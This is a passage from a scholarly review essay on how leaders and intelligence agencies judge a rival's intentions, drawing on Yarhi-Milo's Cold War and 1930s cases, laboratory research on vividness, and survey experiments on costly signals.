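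Comparing Carter with Vance gives a little evidence about what changed Carter's mind. In their first year both men thought Soviet intentions opportunistic at worst. After the invasion Carter thought them expansionist, while Vance called the invasion an aberration and thought its main motive defensive. If the two had held the same beliefs just before the invasion, their different reactions would be good evidence that something other than cost had moved Carter, and the feeling of betrayal would be a strong candidate. But Carter had already grown more suspicious than Vance during 1978, so part of the gap may come from their starting points.

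### Reagan and Gorbachev

Reagan and Gorbachev held summits in Geneva in November 1985, Reykjavik in October 1986, Washington in December 1987 and Moscow in May 1988. The first two meetings did not change Reagan's view of Soviet intentions. In December 1985 he said that Gorbachev was still dedicated to traditional Soviet goals, and in 1986 he said that he had no illusions about the Soviets' ultimate intentions.

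Reagan's view began to shift in 1987, when Gorbachev accepted an American proposal on intermediate-range nuclear missiles that required the Soviet Union to make larger cuts than the United States. Two developments in 1988 then persuaded Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz. The Soviet Union began to withdraw its troops from Afghanistan, which Shultz saw as a break with its principle of never letting a client state go. Gorbachev also proposed domestic reforms to a Communist Party conference, including competitive elections with secret ballots and an independent judiciary. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, considered the reforms revolutionary by Soviet standards.

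This timing fits the behaviour thesis. The case for vividness depends more on the reasons Reagan gave. He wrote that the chemistry between him and Gorbachev had produced "something very close to a friendship", and he repeatedly cited their private talks as evidence that Gorbachev was sincere. Matlock said that once Reagan and Shultz started meeting Gorbachev, they relied on their personal impressions and instincts.

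Reagan was also impressed by small favours. He had privately given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and when some of them began to receive exit permits in 1987, he counted this among Moscow's "real deeds". Yarhi-Milo treats such responses as vivid but nearly costless signals. Reagan may still have learned something from them, since a Soviet leader with no interest in better relations would have had less reason to grant the permits.

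Shultz similarly came to trust Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister. In September 1987 Shevardnadze told him privately that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan within a year, and Shultz believed him, months before Gorbachev publicly announced the withdrawal. Shultz took cheap talk seriously before the Soviet Union carried out the costly act of withdrawing.

Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's first defence secretary, still wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its long-term aggressive designs. Yarhi-Milo considers several explanations. Weinberger had begun with more hawkish views than Reagan or Shultz, he spent less time with Soviet leaders than they did, and he thought the important question was whether Gorbachev was still a communist. Only the second involves vividness, and its effect can't be separated from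 that of the other two in this case. Weinberger's private papers were still classified, so Yarhi-Milo had to rely on his memoirs and interviews.

In her own reading, vivid impressions gave Reagan a context for understanding Gorbachev's costly signals. This is a more modest claim than saying the meetings outweighed the concessions, and it fits the dates better. Reagan was still suspicious after two meetings, when Gorbachev had made few concessions, and Weinberger stayed suspicious even after the concessions.

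Neither Chamberlain's case nor Reagan's cleanly isolates the effect of a vivid impression. Chamberlain's is the better example of such an impression outweighing costly signals, because he trusted Hitler even after Germany had remilitarized the Rhineland and annexed Austria. But he had been hopeful about Hitler before they met, so the meeting may have confirmed a belief more than it created one. Reagan's change of mind is more striking because he had been deeply suspicious of the Soviet Union, but he also had costly signals to justify the change.

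Personal impressions can also count against a rival. *The Personal Touch* (Hall and Yarhi-Milo 2012) argues that leaders treat their impressions of one another as credible evidence of sincerity. It includes the 1961 Vienna summit between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev as a case in which those impressions were negative. Trust is also hard to create deliberately. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-4*, a discussion of Nicholas Wheeler's book *Trusting Enemies*, notes that the conditions for a bond between hostile leaders are extraordinarily demanding and that only one of Wheeler's three cases produced both trust and an agreement.

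### Why the agencies counted weapons

American intelligence analysts interpreted the same events very differently. In 1978 they expected assertive Soviet behaviour to last as long as Moscow saw its own strength rising and the West's declining. The next year Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, wrote that the Soviets would probably seek the greatest political advantage from their growing military superiority over the following three to five years.

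Analysts at the CIA and in the State Department's intelligence bureau thought the Soviet Union was opportunistic, while the military agencies thought it was expansionist. The agencies' views of Soviet aims followed their views of Soviet strength. Those that thought Moscow was highly confident in its power expected more aggression, and those that thought it was weaker expected more moderate aims. Hardly anyone cited costly conduct, such as interventions abroad, as evidence of those aims.

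When Gorbachev began making concessions, the agencies attributed them to Soviet weakness. They said he wanted calmer relations so that the West would spend less on defence while the Soviet economy recovered. In a special estimate of 1986, they identified the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's planned missile shield, as his main worry. In late 1987 they still described his accommodating posture as a deception to serve traditional goals.

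Reagan and Shultz had changed their minds by mid-1988, but in the available estimates, the intelligence agencies did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989. In an estimate issued five days after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, the agencies still called the Warsaw Pact's intentions hostile and warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe.

The agencies revised their view in mid-1989, after Gorbachev announced large troop cuts in Eastern Europe in December 1988 but before American officials accepted in late 1989 that the military balance had changed. If the agencies had relied only on completed cuts, they would probably have waited longer. The announcement may have influenced them, although Yarhi-Milo is right that they put far more weight on arsenals than the politicians did.

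The British Chiefs of Staff reasoned similarly. In 1934 they thought Germany would avoid a war with Britain because it was too weak to win one. In autumn 1936 they recognised that Germany was seeking military superiority and began to see its intentions as more hostile. Their forecasts then followed the pace of rearmament. In late 1937 they thought the German army would probably not be strong enough for a land offensive before 1939–40, and in April 1938 they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942.

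The Chiefs of Staff used these calculations of when Germany could fight to judge its intentions. They may have done so partly because the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence. Yarhi-Milo accepts that this division of labour rules out firm conclusions about how the British services inferred Hitler's long-term aims. The American estimates are a better test of her hypothesis because American analysts did have to assess intentions.

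She gives practical reasons for the focus on weapons. Armies have bases and hold regular exercises, and missiles sit in silos, so analysts can count them and track the totals from year to year. They cannot observe a leader's plans in the same way. Agencies therefore put most of their staff and money into what they can count, and they rely on that expertise when asked about intentions, where figures also look scientific in a briefing.

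The method could become circular, because analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project how many weapons Moscow would build, and then used those projections as evidence of its intentions. An analyst who assumed the Soviet Union was hostile might project a thousand extra warheads and then cite them as a sign of hostility, even though the projection added no new evidence. The American agencies also overestimated Soviet strategic forces in the 1980s, which Yarhi-Milo thinks is partly why they exaggerated Soviet hostility.

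Yarhi-Milo found no sign that American policymakers in either Cold War case relied on the intelligence agencies' estimates to judge Soviet intentions, and Brzezinski complained that the agencies were weak on politics. Turner, who had not met Brezhnev, was inclined to defer to Carter, who had. In an interview with Debenedetti (2016) in *Q&A*, Yarhi-Milo said that Reagan essentially ignored assessments that Gorbachev's accommodation was a ploy. She described reading intentions from personal encounters as "highly biased", but also faulted the agencies for explaining their reasoning poorly to policymakers.

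### What agencies should weigh

Intelligence specialists still disagree about how much weight to give a rival's words. In *Behavior Over Mind*, a paper from the Israeli think tank JISS, Gabi Siboni and Ivan Barbato argue that analysts should begin with conduct that is costly and hard to reverse, such as long-term procurement and sustained deployments. They should then check whether independent indicators agree, and only after that consider speeches and leaks. Siboni and Barbato treat any claim about intent as a hypothesis, and they want analysts to state what evidence would disprove it.

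Two Israeli failures motivate this advice. In 1973 analysts assumed that Egypt and Syria would not attack unless certain conditions were met, so they explained away the preparations they saw. Before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence had Hamas's detailed plan for an offensive but thought it aspirational. Siboni and Barbato accept that a plan alone proves little, but say this one should have made analysts take Hamas's training and rehearsals more seriously.

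*Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order* (Bick and Potter, 2026) argues that American agencies should give leaders' public statements more weight relative to military capabilities and past behaviour. They think discounting rhetoric was often reasonable but has become more damaging as personal rule spreads and international institutions weaken. In their view, statements are a better guide to long-term aims than to the timing or method of an attack. Vladimir Putin, for example, had spoken for years about keeping Ukraine out of the West's orbit, yet days before he invaded, he told the German chancellor that he would pull troops back.

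That distinction fits the 1930s well. Vansittart relied on Hitler's public speeches and writings about what Germany should become, while Chamberlain relied on a private promise about what Hitler would do next. Hitler could have said either thing without meaning it, but he had much more reason to lie about his next move.

Both papers use Russia's invasion of Ukraine as evidence. JISS points to the fuel, medical supplies and bridging equipment that Russia moved forward, while Bick and Potter cite an essay Putin published in the summer of 2021. Both readings can be right, since the essay was evidence of Putin's aims and the supplies were evidence that he might act soon. But each paper mostly chooses cases in which the kind of evidence it favours proved correct. To estimate a likelihood ratio, an agency would also need to know how often leaders make threats they never carry out and how often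 military build-ups end without war.

Starting with behaviour would not have settled the argument about Gorbachev either. In 1987 the Soviet Union accepted an unequal missile treaty but continued to modernise its forces. Binding commitments and procurement both count as weighty evidence in the Israeli paper, so analysts following its advice would still have had to decide which mattered more.

### Objections and limits

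Yarhi-Milo's evidence on the American agencies draws on National Intelligence Estimates, which may hide the most interesting views within the agencies because many agencies must approve each estimate. *The Image of the Enemy*, a review in Reviews in History of a collection of essays on intelligence since 1945, criticises one contributor for relying too much on these estimates, which may be too sanitised to reveal much. Yarhi-Milo supplemented the estimates with interviews of five former intelligence officials, and recommends that future researchers study individual agencies as well as their joint reports.

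Fischer called the CIA's analysis of Gorbachev prescient because analysts had seen that his leadership was more likely to dissolve the Soviet Union than to strengthen it. He and Yarhi-Milo could both be right, since analysts may have correctly predicted where Gorbachev's reforms would lead while misjudging what he wanted from them. The CIA's *Watching the Bear*, for which outside scholars reviewed the agency's Soviet analysis, records a wider dispute. Some observers think the intelligence was adequate and policymakers missed the opportunities it gave them.

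Another objection is that officials may simply have been defending their departments. Weinberger ran the Pentagon and Vance ran the State Department, and each held the view one would expect from his department. Yarhi-Milo replies that both men kept defending their views long after leaving office. In Britain, moreover, the Foreign Office was more alarmed about Germany than the Chiefs of Staff were. She still thinks the influence of bureaucratic roles needs more research.

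The subjective credibility hypothesis is also hard to refute. Yarhi-Milo concedes that it can't predict when a given leader will change their mind, only which leaders are more likely to. If a leader ignores a costly act, the hypothesis can explain this by the leader's expectations, and if the leader responds, by the leader's theory of what such acts mean. Her vividness prediction is more precise, but fewer cases support it.

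All the observers she studied were from Western democracies, because the records available from other governments are too thin. Politics and psychology seem to affect intelligence elsewhere too. In *Image of the Enemy*, a review of the same collection of essays, Manosevitz notes that the collection includes Soviet, Israeli and Pakistani cases. Goulden (2015), reviewing a book on Soviet leaders, quotes its account of Gorbachev telling his intelligence chiefs in 1987 that he needed the truth, and later ignoring reports he did not want to hear. This suggests that Soviet leaders could disregard their agencies too, but not that they replaced the reports with personal impressions.

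Yarhi-Milo does not ask which observers were right, which would require establishing what the German and Soviet leaders themselves believed about their intentions at the time. Chamberlain used much the same method as Reagan and trusted Hitler, so the study does not show simply that Reagan saw the truth and his analysts missed it.

In *Against Optimism*, the political scientist Sebastian Rosato challenges the view that great powers can sometimes estimate each other's intentions with confidence, whether from first-hand access, declarations, interests or actions. In *Correspondence* (2015), Glaser, Kydd and colleagues had responded to an earlier article of his. Rosato and these critics disagree about what states can learn, whereas Yarhi-Milo studies how leaders form their judgments. Still, her findings count against the idea that leaders always assume the worst about a powerful rival, since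 Chamberlain and Vance did not.

She criticises the theory of costly signalling for not predicting which signals a leader will notice when signals conflict, but she doesn't reject it. Among leaders, the behaviour thesis did better than the capabilities thesis in all three cases, and several of the largest changes of mind followed costly acts.

### From summit meetings to secret sites

The vivid evidence in Yarhi-Milo's cases comes mainly from meetings and private assurances, so the study does not directly test whether a discovery made by surveillance has the same effect as a personal meeting. The closest example to a newly discovered site is the Soviet brigade in Cuba, which alarmed Washington in 1979. Brzezinski took it as a sign of expansionism, but Carter and Vance did not.

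The intelligence reports of the winter of 1938–39 offer another partial comparison. They were secret, specific and frightening, and they moved Halifax and most of the Cabinet, though not Chamberlain, who still had Hitler's assurances. Yarhi-Milo notes that British policymakers seem to have relied on reports from human sources much more than on the Chiefs of Staff's strategic reviews. A dramatic secret could evidently get attention that aircraft production figures could not. The comparison is only partial because the reports described what Hitler was planning, while a photograph of a hidden building shows only what a rival has built.

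If personal assurances carry that much weight, the effect of exposing a secret site should depend on what the rival leader has said in person. A prime minister who trusts the rival might accept an innocent explanation for a site nobody had asked about. But if the rival had personally denied that the site existed, its discovery would reveal a capability and also show that the denial was false. The invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan similarly showed Chamberlain and Carter that they had been given false assurances.

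## Whether vivid information weighs more in laboratory studies

Yarhi-Milo's argument about leaders relies on the general claim that people give vivid information more weight than equally informative dull information. Nisbett and Ross made this claim in 1980 alongside their definition of vividness. Researchers have since tested it many times, mostly by giving students vivid or dull versions of the same message. On average the effect is small, but it varies a lot between studies.

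### Why vividness might matter

One explanation is that vivid information is easier to remember. People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, called this the availability heuristic. In experiments with 877 people, they found that it usually works, because common things tend to come to mind more easily, but that it leads to systematic errors because other factors also affect memory. For example, a president who remembers a photograph of one hidden missile base but not a table of twenty declared ones may overestimate how much of the rival's force is hidden.

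How easy it feels to recall examples seems to matter, as well as the number recalled. Winkielman, Schwarz and Belli (1998) describe an earlier experiment in which some people recalled six examples of their own assertive behaviour and others recalled twelve. Those who recalled twelve then rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because they found the task hard. This did not happen when the researchers led people to blame the difficulty on something irrelevant.

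People may also trust first-hand accounts more than statistics. Eugene Borgida and Richard Nisbett reported in 1977 that a few students' comments, made in person, influenced other students' course choices more than average ratings did. *Beyond the Obvious*, a study of mental imagery in decision-making, cites their work as evidence that vivid information carries disproportionate weight. But someone speaking in person can give reasons and show how strongly they feel, so the comments may have been more informative than the ratings.

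A third explanation is the psychologist Paul Slovic's affect heuristic, in which people use a quick good or bad feeling to judge how risky something is. Strong feelings can make people neglect probability. *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles* cites an experiment in which people reacted to emotionally charged outcomes in nearly the same way whether the probability was 1% or 99%. A leader who reacted this way to a secret site would think about what the site could do and overlook how likely its owner was to be hostile.

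Fear could also result from the leader's judgment. *On the relationship between personal experience, affect and risk perception*, a paper on climate change, points out that much of this research assumes that feelings drive judgments of risk. But a leader who already thinks a rival is dangerous may find a photograph frightening for that reason.

### Early evidence against a general effect

In *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982), Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the laboratory evidence and concluded that the effect was "weak if existent at all". They partly blamed the many imprecise ways researchers had varied vividness. They also suspected that laboratories were a poor place to look for the effect, because a vivid report should stand out when a reader has many reports to get through, but participants in an experiment usually have one message in front of them and know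 they should read it.

In 1986, Jonathan Shedler and Melvin Manis tested whether vivid information influences judgment because it is easier to remember. According to Blondé and Girandola, adding photographs made arguments easier to recall and also changed people's judgments, but the two effects were not linked in a causal model. The photographs apparently influenced judgment by some means other than memory. By contrast, a 1980 study by Robert Reyes and colleagues fits the memory explanation well, because vividness affected judgment only after a delay.

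Rebecca Collins and colleagues argued in 1988 that vivid information only seems more persuasive. In two experiments, people rated vivid messages as more persuasive than dull ones, but the vivid messages did not change their attitudes any more than the dull ones did.

Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly then tested Taylor and Thompson's idea about attention. They played people vivid or dull recorded messages and either told them to pay attention or let them attend to whatever they liked. Frey and Eagly expected vividness to make the message more persuasive when people were free to ignore it, but it made the message less persuasive, and a second experiment had the same result. They suggested that the vivid language called up images that distracted people from the argument. Vividness did not make the message less persuasive when people were told to pay attention.

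### An experiment on relevant and distracting images

Smith and Shaffer (2000), in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, thought that the content of the images might explain these mixed results. One of Frey and Eagly's messages argued that airlines should not publicise terrorist threats. The vivid version said that publicity would give "these foaming martyrs" what they wanted, but anyone who pictured such a person at the airport would probably want to hear about the threat.

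Smith and Shaffer recruited 288 psychology students for a supposed study of personality and memory. They first asked the students to look at material for an unrelated future study, so that nobody would feel obliged to read it especially carefully. Each student had one minute to read one of six messages arguing against publicising every threat.

The messages came in three styles, each with a strong-argument version and a weak-argument version. One style was dull, another used distracting images much like Frey and Eagly's, and the third used images that supported the conclusion, such as a spotty prankster making hoax calls. One weak argument was that panicking passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. The students then rated the proposal on three nine-point scales and filled in a questionnaire on how much they enjoyed thinking.

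The researchers wanted to know how well the students could tell strong arguments from weak ones. A student who had thought about the message should find the strong version much more convincing than the weak one.

| Style of message | Average rating, weak arguments | Average rating, strong arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | 3.67 | 5.75 | 2.08 |
| Vivid, distracting images | 4.08 | 5.27 | 1.19 |
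| Vivid, relevant images | 3.90 | 6.49 | 2.59 |

The gap between strong and weak arguments was significantly larger with relevant images than with distracting ones, though neither gap differed significantly from the one for the dull message. Relevant images seem to have helped the strong arguments but done little for the weak ones, which is some evidence against the worry that a striking picture will make people believe a bad argument.

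Among students who enjoyed thinking, vividness made no detectable difference. Among the others, distracting images removed any clear difference between their responses to strong and weak arguments. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so the experiment is only suggestive evidence that vividness doesn't affect people who enjoy thinking.

### How large the average effect is

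Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants. On average, making a message vivid moved attitudes toward the message's position by 0.31 standard deviations, and intentions to act on it by 0.39. When they removed outliers, the effects fell to 0.17 and 0.22. With an effect of 0.31, a randomly chosen reader of the vivid version would be more persuaded than a randomly chosen reader of the dull version about 59% of the time. With an effect of 0.17, this would happen about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if vividness had no effect.

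Even these estimates may be too high. The meta-analysis left out experiments that reported a non-significant result without enough data to calculate its size. The spread of results was also lopsided, which can happen when journals reject small studies with null results. Blondé and Girandola thought publication bias unlikely because a statistical test for it was not significant, but it was close to significance (p = 0.07 for attitudes and 0.09 for intentions).

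O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, compared vividness with 29 other ways of changing a message. They reanalysed meta-analyses covering 1,149 studies and expressed each effect as a correlation, where zero means no effect. They also calculated prediction intervals, the ranges expected to contain 95% of effects in similar future studies.

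| Change to the message | Average effect | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| More evidence | 0.23 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
| Stronger arguments | 0.19 | −0.08 to 0.44 |
| Vivid instead of dull | 0.15 | −0.17 to 0.44 |
| A story instead of no story | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.24 |
| Pictures added to text | 0.06 | −0.24 to 0.34 |
| An identifiable victim | 0.05 | −0.17 to 0.27 |

O'Keefe and Hoeken took their figure for vividness from Blondé and Girandola's 37 effects on attitudes, so it does not independently confirm the earlier result. They added a prediction interval, which includes negative values. If the effects follow a bell curve, an interval this wide implies that vividness would backfire in roughly one study in six.

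In the other rows, adding pictures to text had a smaller average effect than vividness in general, which is relevant because a photograph of a secret site is a picture added to text. Messages with statistical evidence were about as persuasive as those with narrative evidence, which is hard to reconcile with a general preference for personal accounts. Adding more evidence had a larger and much more consistent effect than making a message vivid.

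### When vivid detail helps or backfires

Blondé and Girandola's meta-analysis did not support Smith and Shaffer's explanation. The effect of vividness did not differ significantly between experiments in which the vivid details fitted the argument and those in which they didn't. But those experiments also differed in their topics and methods, whereas Smith and Shaffer randomly assigned people to different images on one topic. Smith and Shaffer's experiment is better evidence that relevance can matter, while the meta-analysis suggests that relevance doesn't explain much of the disagreement between studies.

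Relevance also depends on what the evidence is meant to prove. A leader distracted by imagining a hidden plant in use might not notice that the photograph is better evidence of the rival's capabilities than of its plans.

The direction of the effect may depend on people's existing beliefs. The experiments in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* (Kisielius and Sternthal, 1984) supported the idea that vividness helps or hurts a message depending on how favourable the information that comes to mind is. A photograph of a secret site might remind a suspicious minister of broken treaties and a trusting one of the rival's fear of attack. Vividness could then make their opinions diverge without changing the average, and a study that measured only the average would miss the effect.

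Blondé and Girandola found larger effects on attitudes for positive topics than for negative ones. But every topic they classed as positive was commercial and none of the negative ones was. The difference may have more to do with advertising, so it may not mean that a friendly summit would sway a leader more than a threatening discovery would.

They also found larger effects in experiments where people remembered more of the message. This result comes from only eight experiments for attitudes and four for intentions. Shedler and Manis's finding is also a reason to doubt that better memory caused the larger effects.

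Participants in Frey and Eagly's experiments did not have to weigh a vivid message against a dull one that supported the opposite conclusion, so the results do not settle how people weigh conflicting evidence. The leader in the opening situation would have both a photograph of the secret building and an inspectors' report on the dismantled missiles. If the photograph took up most of a short meeting, the report could have less influence even if the leader fully understood both.

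### Whether the results carry over to leaders

About four-fifths of the experiments in the meta-analysis used students. The few with other participants, such as passers-by, internet users and pensioners, found effects ranging from 0.09 to 2.22, so there is no sign that vividness matters only to students.

Blondé and Girandola also report that vividness had more effect on the intentions of older people. But only six experiments contributed to that result, and in five of them the participants' average age was about 20. The sixth, a Dutch health study with an average age of 38, had the largest effect in the whole collection. One unusual study can't show that older people, let alone older leaders, are more easily swayed by vividness.

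Leaders have reasons to think hard about a rival's intentions, and staff to help them. Smith and Shaffer's more thoughtful students seemed unaffected by vividness, and vividness no longer distracted people when Frey and Eagly told them to pay attention. But Ann McGill and Punam Anand found in 1989 that vividness had an effect only when they told people to think carefully about the vivid details. Although their experiment had just 30 participants, it is a reason not to assume that careful thought always protects people from being swayed by vividness. Careful thought may help people ignore irrelevant images while making them draw more conclusions from relevant ones.

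Staff could also weaken or strengthen the effect of vivid information. An analyst can point out that a photograph adds nothing to last spring's estimate. But another official may put the photograph at the front of the briefing and the estimate in an annex, so the leader never gets a chance to weigh them equally. More time does not always help either, since in Reyes's study vividness had an effect only after a delay.

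The experiments may also have used fairly mild vividness. Smith and Shaffer's students rated the vivid messages about airlines at 5.7 on a nine-point scale and the dull one at 4.6. A meeting with Hitler or a photograph of missiles within range of one's capital would presumably differ much more in vividness from a table of figures. Stronger vividness might have a stronger effect, though this would not explain why vividness sometimes has the opposite effect.

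These experiments also compare two groups with each other, not with a correct answer. If people respond more to a vivid warning than to a dull one, they may be overreacting to the vivid one or underreacting to the dull one. The experiments measure how much people agree with a message, whereas a leader has to estimate how likely a rival is to be hostile.

These effects can still be roughly converted into percentage points. Suppose ministers' estimates of the chance of hostility have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. An effect of 0.31 would then move the average estimate by about 6 points, and an effect of 0.17 by about 3. In the worked example earlier, doubling the weight on the secret site raised the estimate by 17 points, from 46% to 63%. Vividness would need an effect of about 0.85 to match that. Some experiments have found effects that large, but the average effect is much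 smaller. The average is probably a better guide to the effect of adding a photograph to a routine briefing than to the effect of a summit meeting or a discovery that dominates the news for weeks.

Collins's result gives historians a specific reason to doubt officials' accounts of what persuaded them. Her participants rated vivid messages as more persuasive than dull ones, although the vivid messages had not changed their views any more than the dull ones had. An official who described a photograph as decisive could be making the same mistake.

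## How politicians and the public read signals in survey experiments

In a typical survey experiment on foreign policy, a researcher writes a short account of a dispute between countries, varies one detail at random and compares the answers of people who read different versions. The best-known of these experiments test whether cost makes a signal more believable, but a few are also relevant to bad news and discoveries.

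### Politicians and costly signals

In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) tested the two classic kinds of costly signal, tied hands and sunk costs, on decision makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, and on members of the public. Both kinds of signal raised assessments of a state's resolve in both groups.

This result counts against any strong claim that leaders ignore costly signals. If politicians thought such signals worthless, or didn't understand why cost is informative, the signals would not have changed their answers. But the result is compatible with the selective attention thesis, which is about what leaders notice. A politician who reads a short survey scenario can hardly miss the signal in it, while a prime minister might overlook the same news deep in a long briefing. When archival records show a leader discounting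 a costly act, as Weinberger did with Gorbachev's concessions, inattention or earlier beliefs are likelier reasons than a failure to understand the signal, because politicians evidently can follow the logic.

The politicians varied a lot in how credible they found the signals, depending on their general outlook on foreign policy and not on their military or political experience. On this evidence, two generals with opposite outlooks would disagree about a signal more than a general and a civilian with the same outlook. Outlook alone could therefore have produced much of the disagreement between Weinberger and Shultz.

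The experiment also measured resolve rather than intentions, so it does not show whether costly signals change leaders' views of what a rival wants. The difference matters because an observer who treats resolve as evidence of wide ambitions will conclude that every resolute rival is expansionist.

### How large a cost people need to see

A signal can also fail because the receiver does not respond to it. Quek (2016), in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?*, had people play signalling games with real incentives. Senders randomly assigned high resolve were more likely to pay a sunk cost, as the theory predicts. But receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid.

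The price, 2 on a scale from 0 to 10, may have been too low to impress anyone. In theory it was enough, because given the payoffs, only a resolved sender should have paid it. But to see this, a receiver had to work through the sender's payoffs as well as their own.

Quek's later experiments varied the size of four kinds of cost. In December 2017 he recruited 1,707 American adults online. They read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. He kept the countries anonymous so that participants could not rely on what they knew about real ones. Each participant read about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10, and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

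| Kind of cost | Credibility at cost 0 | At cost 2 | At cost 10 | Change from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Instalment costs | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 (not significant) |
| Reducible costs | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

Quek concludes that high costs of every kind can improve credibility. The evidence is weakest for instalment costs, where a high cost improved credibility significantly more than a low one (p = 0.04) but not significantly more than no cost. Quek suggests that people discount future payments. If so, a government that pays for years to host foreign inspectors may gain less credibility than one would expect from the total cost.

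Low costs made a threat more credible only when the sender could recover them. With the other three kinds of cost, a threat that cost 2 was no more credible than a free one. Its average rating was slightly lower, but those differences could easily be due to chance. This fits Fearon's argument that a half-hearted signal looks like weakness, and it may explain why the receivers in the earlier games ignored a sunk cost of 2. The experiments tested only threats, but if reassurance works the same way, a government that scraps a handful of missiles may not reassure the foreign public at all.

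The wording of the scenarios seems to have mattered as well. When the cost was zero, all four signals were the same in substance, because X paid nothing no matter what it did. Yet their average credibility ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, a gap of 1.34 points, which is larger than the effect of the highest sunk cost. The two higher averages came from versions in which X "will pay" a cost of 0, and the two lower ones from versions in which X "has paid" it. Perhaps mentioning future payments made X sound committed.

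Converting these effects to standard deviations allows a rough comparison with vividness. Judging from Quek's significance tests, ratings had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the highest cost raised credibility by about 0.4 standard deviations for sunk costs, 0.2 for tied hands and 0.9 for reducible costs. In Blondé and Girandola's meta-analysis, vividness moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations on average, or 0.17 without outliers. The comparison may overstate the relative effect of cost, since it uses Quek's highest cost level and many of the vivid messages were fairly mild. It gives little support to the idea that either cost or vividness overwhelms the other in the public's judgment.

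Cheap talk may have persuaded some people too. In Quek's survey, 54% of those who read about a sunk cost of zero found the threat credible. In the earlier games, a free threat deterred 51% of the online players who received one and 56% of those in a laboratory at MIT. None of the three groups had a comparison group that received no threat, so we can't tell how many people the threat itself persuaded.

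### Other evidence of resolve

Observers also consider more than how costly a signal is. Kertzer, Renshon and Yarhi-Milo (2019), in *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?*, used a conjoint experiment, which varies many features of a dispute at once to estimate how much each affects people's judgments. Members of the public relied heavily on a state's capabilities, its stakes in the dispute, its signals and its past actions. Sunk costs and tied hands both made a state more credible, as they had in the Knesset study.

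If people infer resolve from strength, the exposure of a hidden weapons plant will make its owner look more willing to fight, even though the owner sent no signal. People could then easily conclude that the owner is planning an attack, although the plant is direct evidence only of strength. A researcher who asked only how threatening the owner seemed could not tell whether people had inferred strength, resolve, or a plan to attack.

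### Why a costly reassurance can divide opinion

In the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted inspections and limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. In *The Price of Peace*, Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019) used the agreement in two survey experiments on the American public. They expected to find motivated scepticism, in which people embrace information that fits their wider beliefs and dismiss information that does not.

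The results fit that pattern. The costly signal had the least effect on the people who most needed reassurance. Those who needed it least were the most likely to change their beliefs, so the signal pushed opinions further apart.

Some polarisation is compatible with careful reasoning, as the earlier example of two observers and a secret site showed. But reassurance should usually narrow disagreement if everyone interprets it alike. Suppose a trusting person puts the chance that Iran is hostile at 10% and a sceptic puts it at 60%. Both believe that a hostile government would be one third as likely as a benign one to accept the terms. After the agreement, their estimates should fall to about 4% and 33%. The sceptic's estimate should fall much further, shrinking the gap between them from 50 percentage points to about 30.

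For the gap to grow, the sceptic has to see the agreement as weaker evidence. If the sceptic thinks a hostile government would be nine tenths as likely to sign as a benign one, their estimate falls only to about 57%, and the gap widens to 54 points. This view may be reasonable, since a hostile Iran would also have wanted the sanctions lifted. It would be motivated reasoning if the sceptic had previously said that a hostile Iran would never accept such terms.

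Kertzer and colleagues conclude that a state has to know something about its audience's outlook to reassure that audience. The differences among the Knesset members support this conclusion. A president deciding whether to cut missiles should perhaps ask who in the rival's cabinet will interpret the cut, since it might reassure the foreign minister but not the defence minister.

### Bad news and good news

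Kim (2022), in *Quick on the Draw*, compared how people read threatening and reassuring acts. In a survey experiment, a representative sample of the American public took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as credible evidence of hostility, but did not regard the withdrawal of even a large part as conciliatory. Kim attributes the difference to a negativity bias, a tendency to give bad news more weight than good news.

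The fact that withdrawn troops can return does not by itself justify treating a small mobilisation as stronger evidence than a large withdrawal. It does mean that a hostile state gives up little by withdrawing, but mobilised troops can also go home, and frightened states mobilise too. An observer would need another reason, such as a belief that hostile states often stage withdrawals to lull their rivals.

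Kim's result makes the opening situation harder to interpret. Troop movements produced this imbalance without anyone discovering a hidden site, so people might give a secret building more weight than a missile cut simply because the building is bad news, even if its discovery is undramatic.

### What a satellite photograph adds

Private companies now sell satellite images of a quality once available only to governments. In *Private Eyes in the Sky*, Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021) used survey experiments to study how such images affect public support for leaders and their foreign policies. They found that commercial images can shift public opinion and, depending on what they show, can strengthen or weaken the effect of similar information from a government.

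Their explanation concerns who supplies the information. A think tank with its own photographs can verify a government's claim or reveal something the government has not acknowledged. The photographs may also be vivid, so an experiment needs a text-only report from the same think tank to separate the effect of the picture from the effect of an independent source. Support for a policy also does not necessarily reflect a belief about a rival's intentions. A voter might want a tougher policy because the rival is stronger than expected, or because the government seems to have been hiding the truth.

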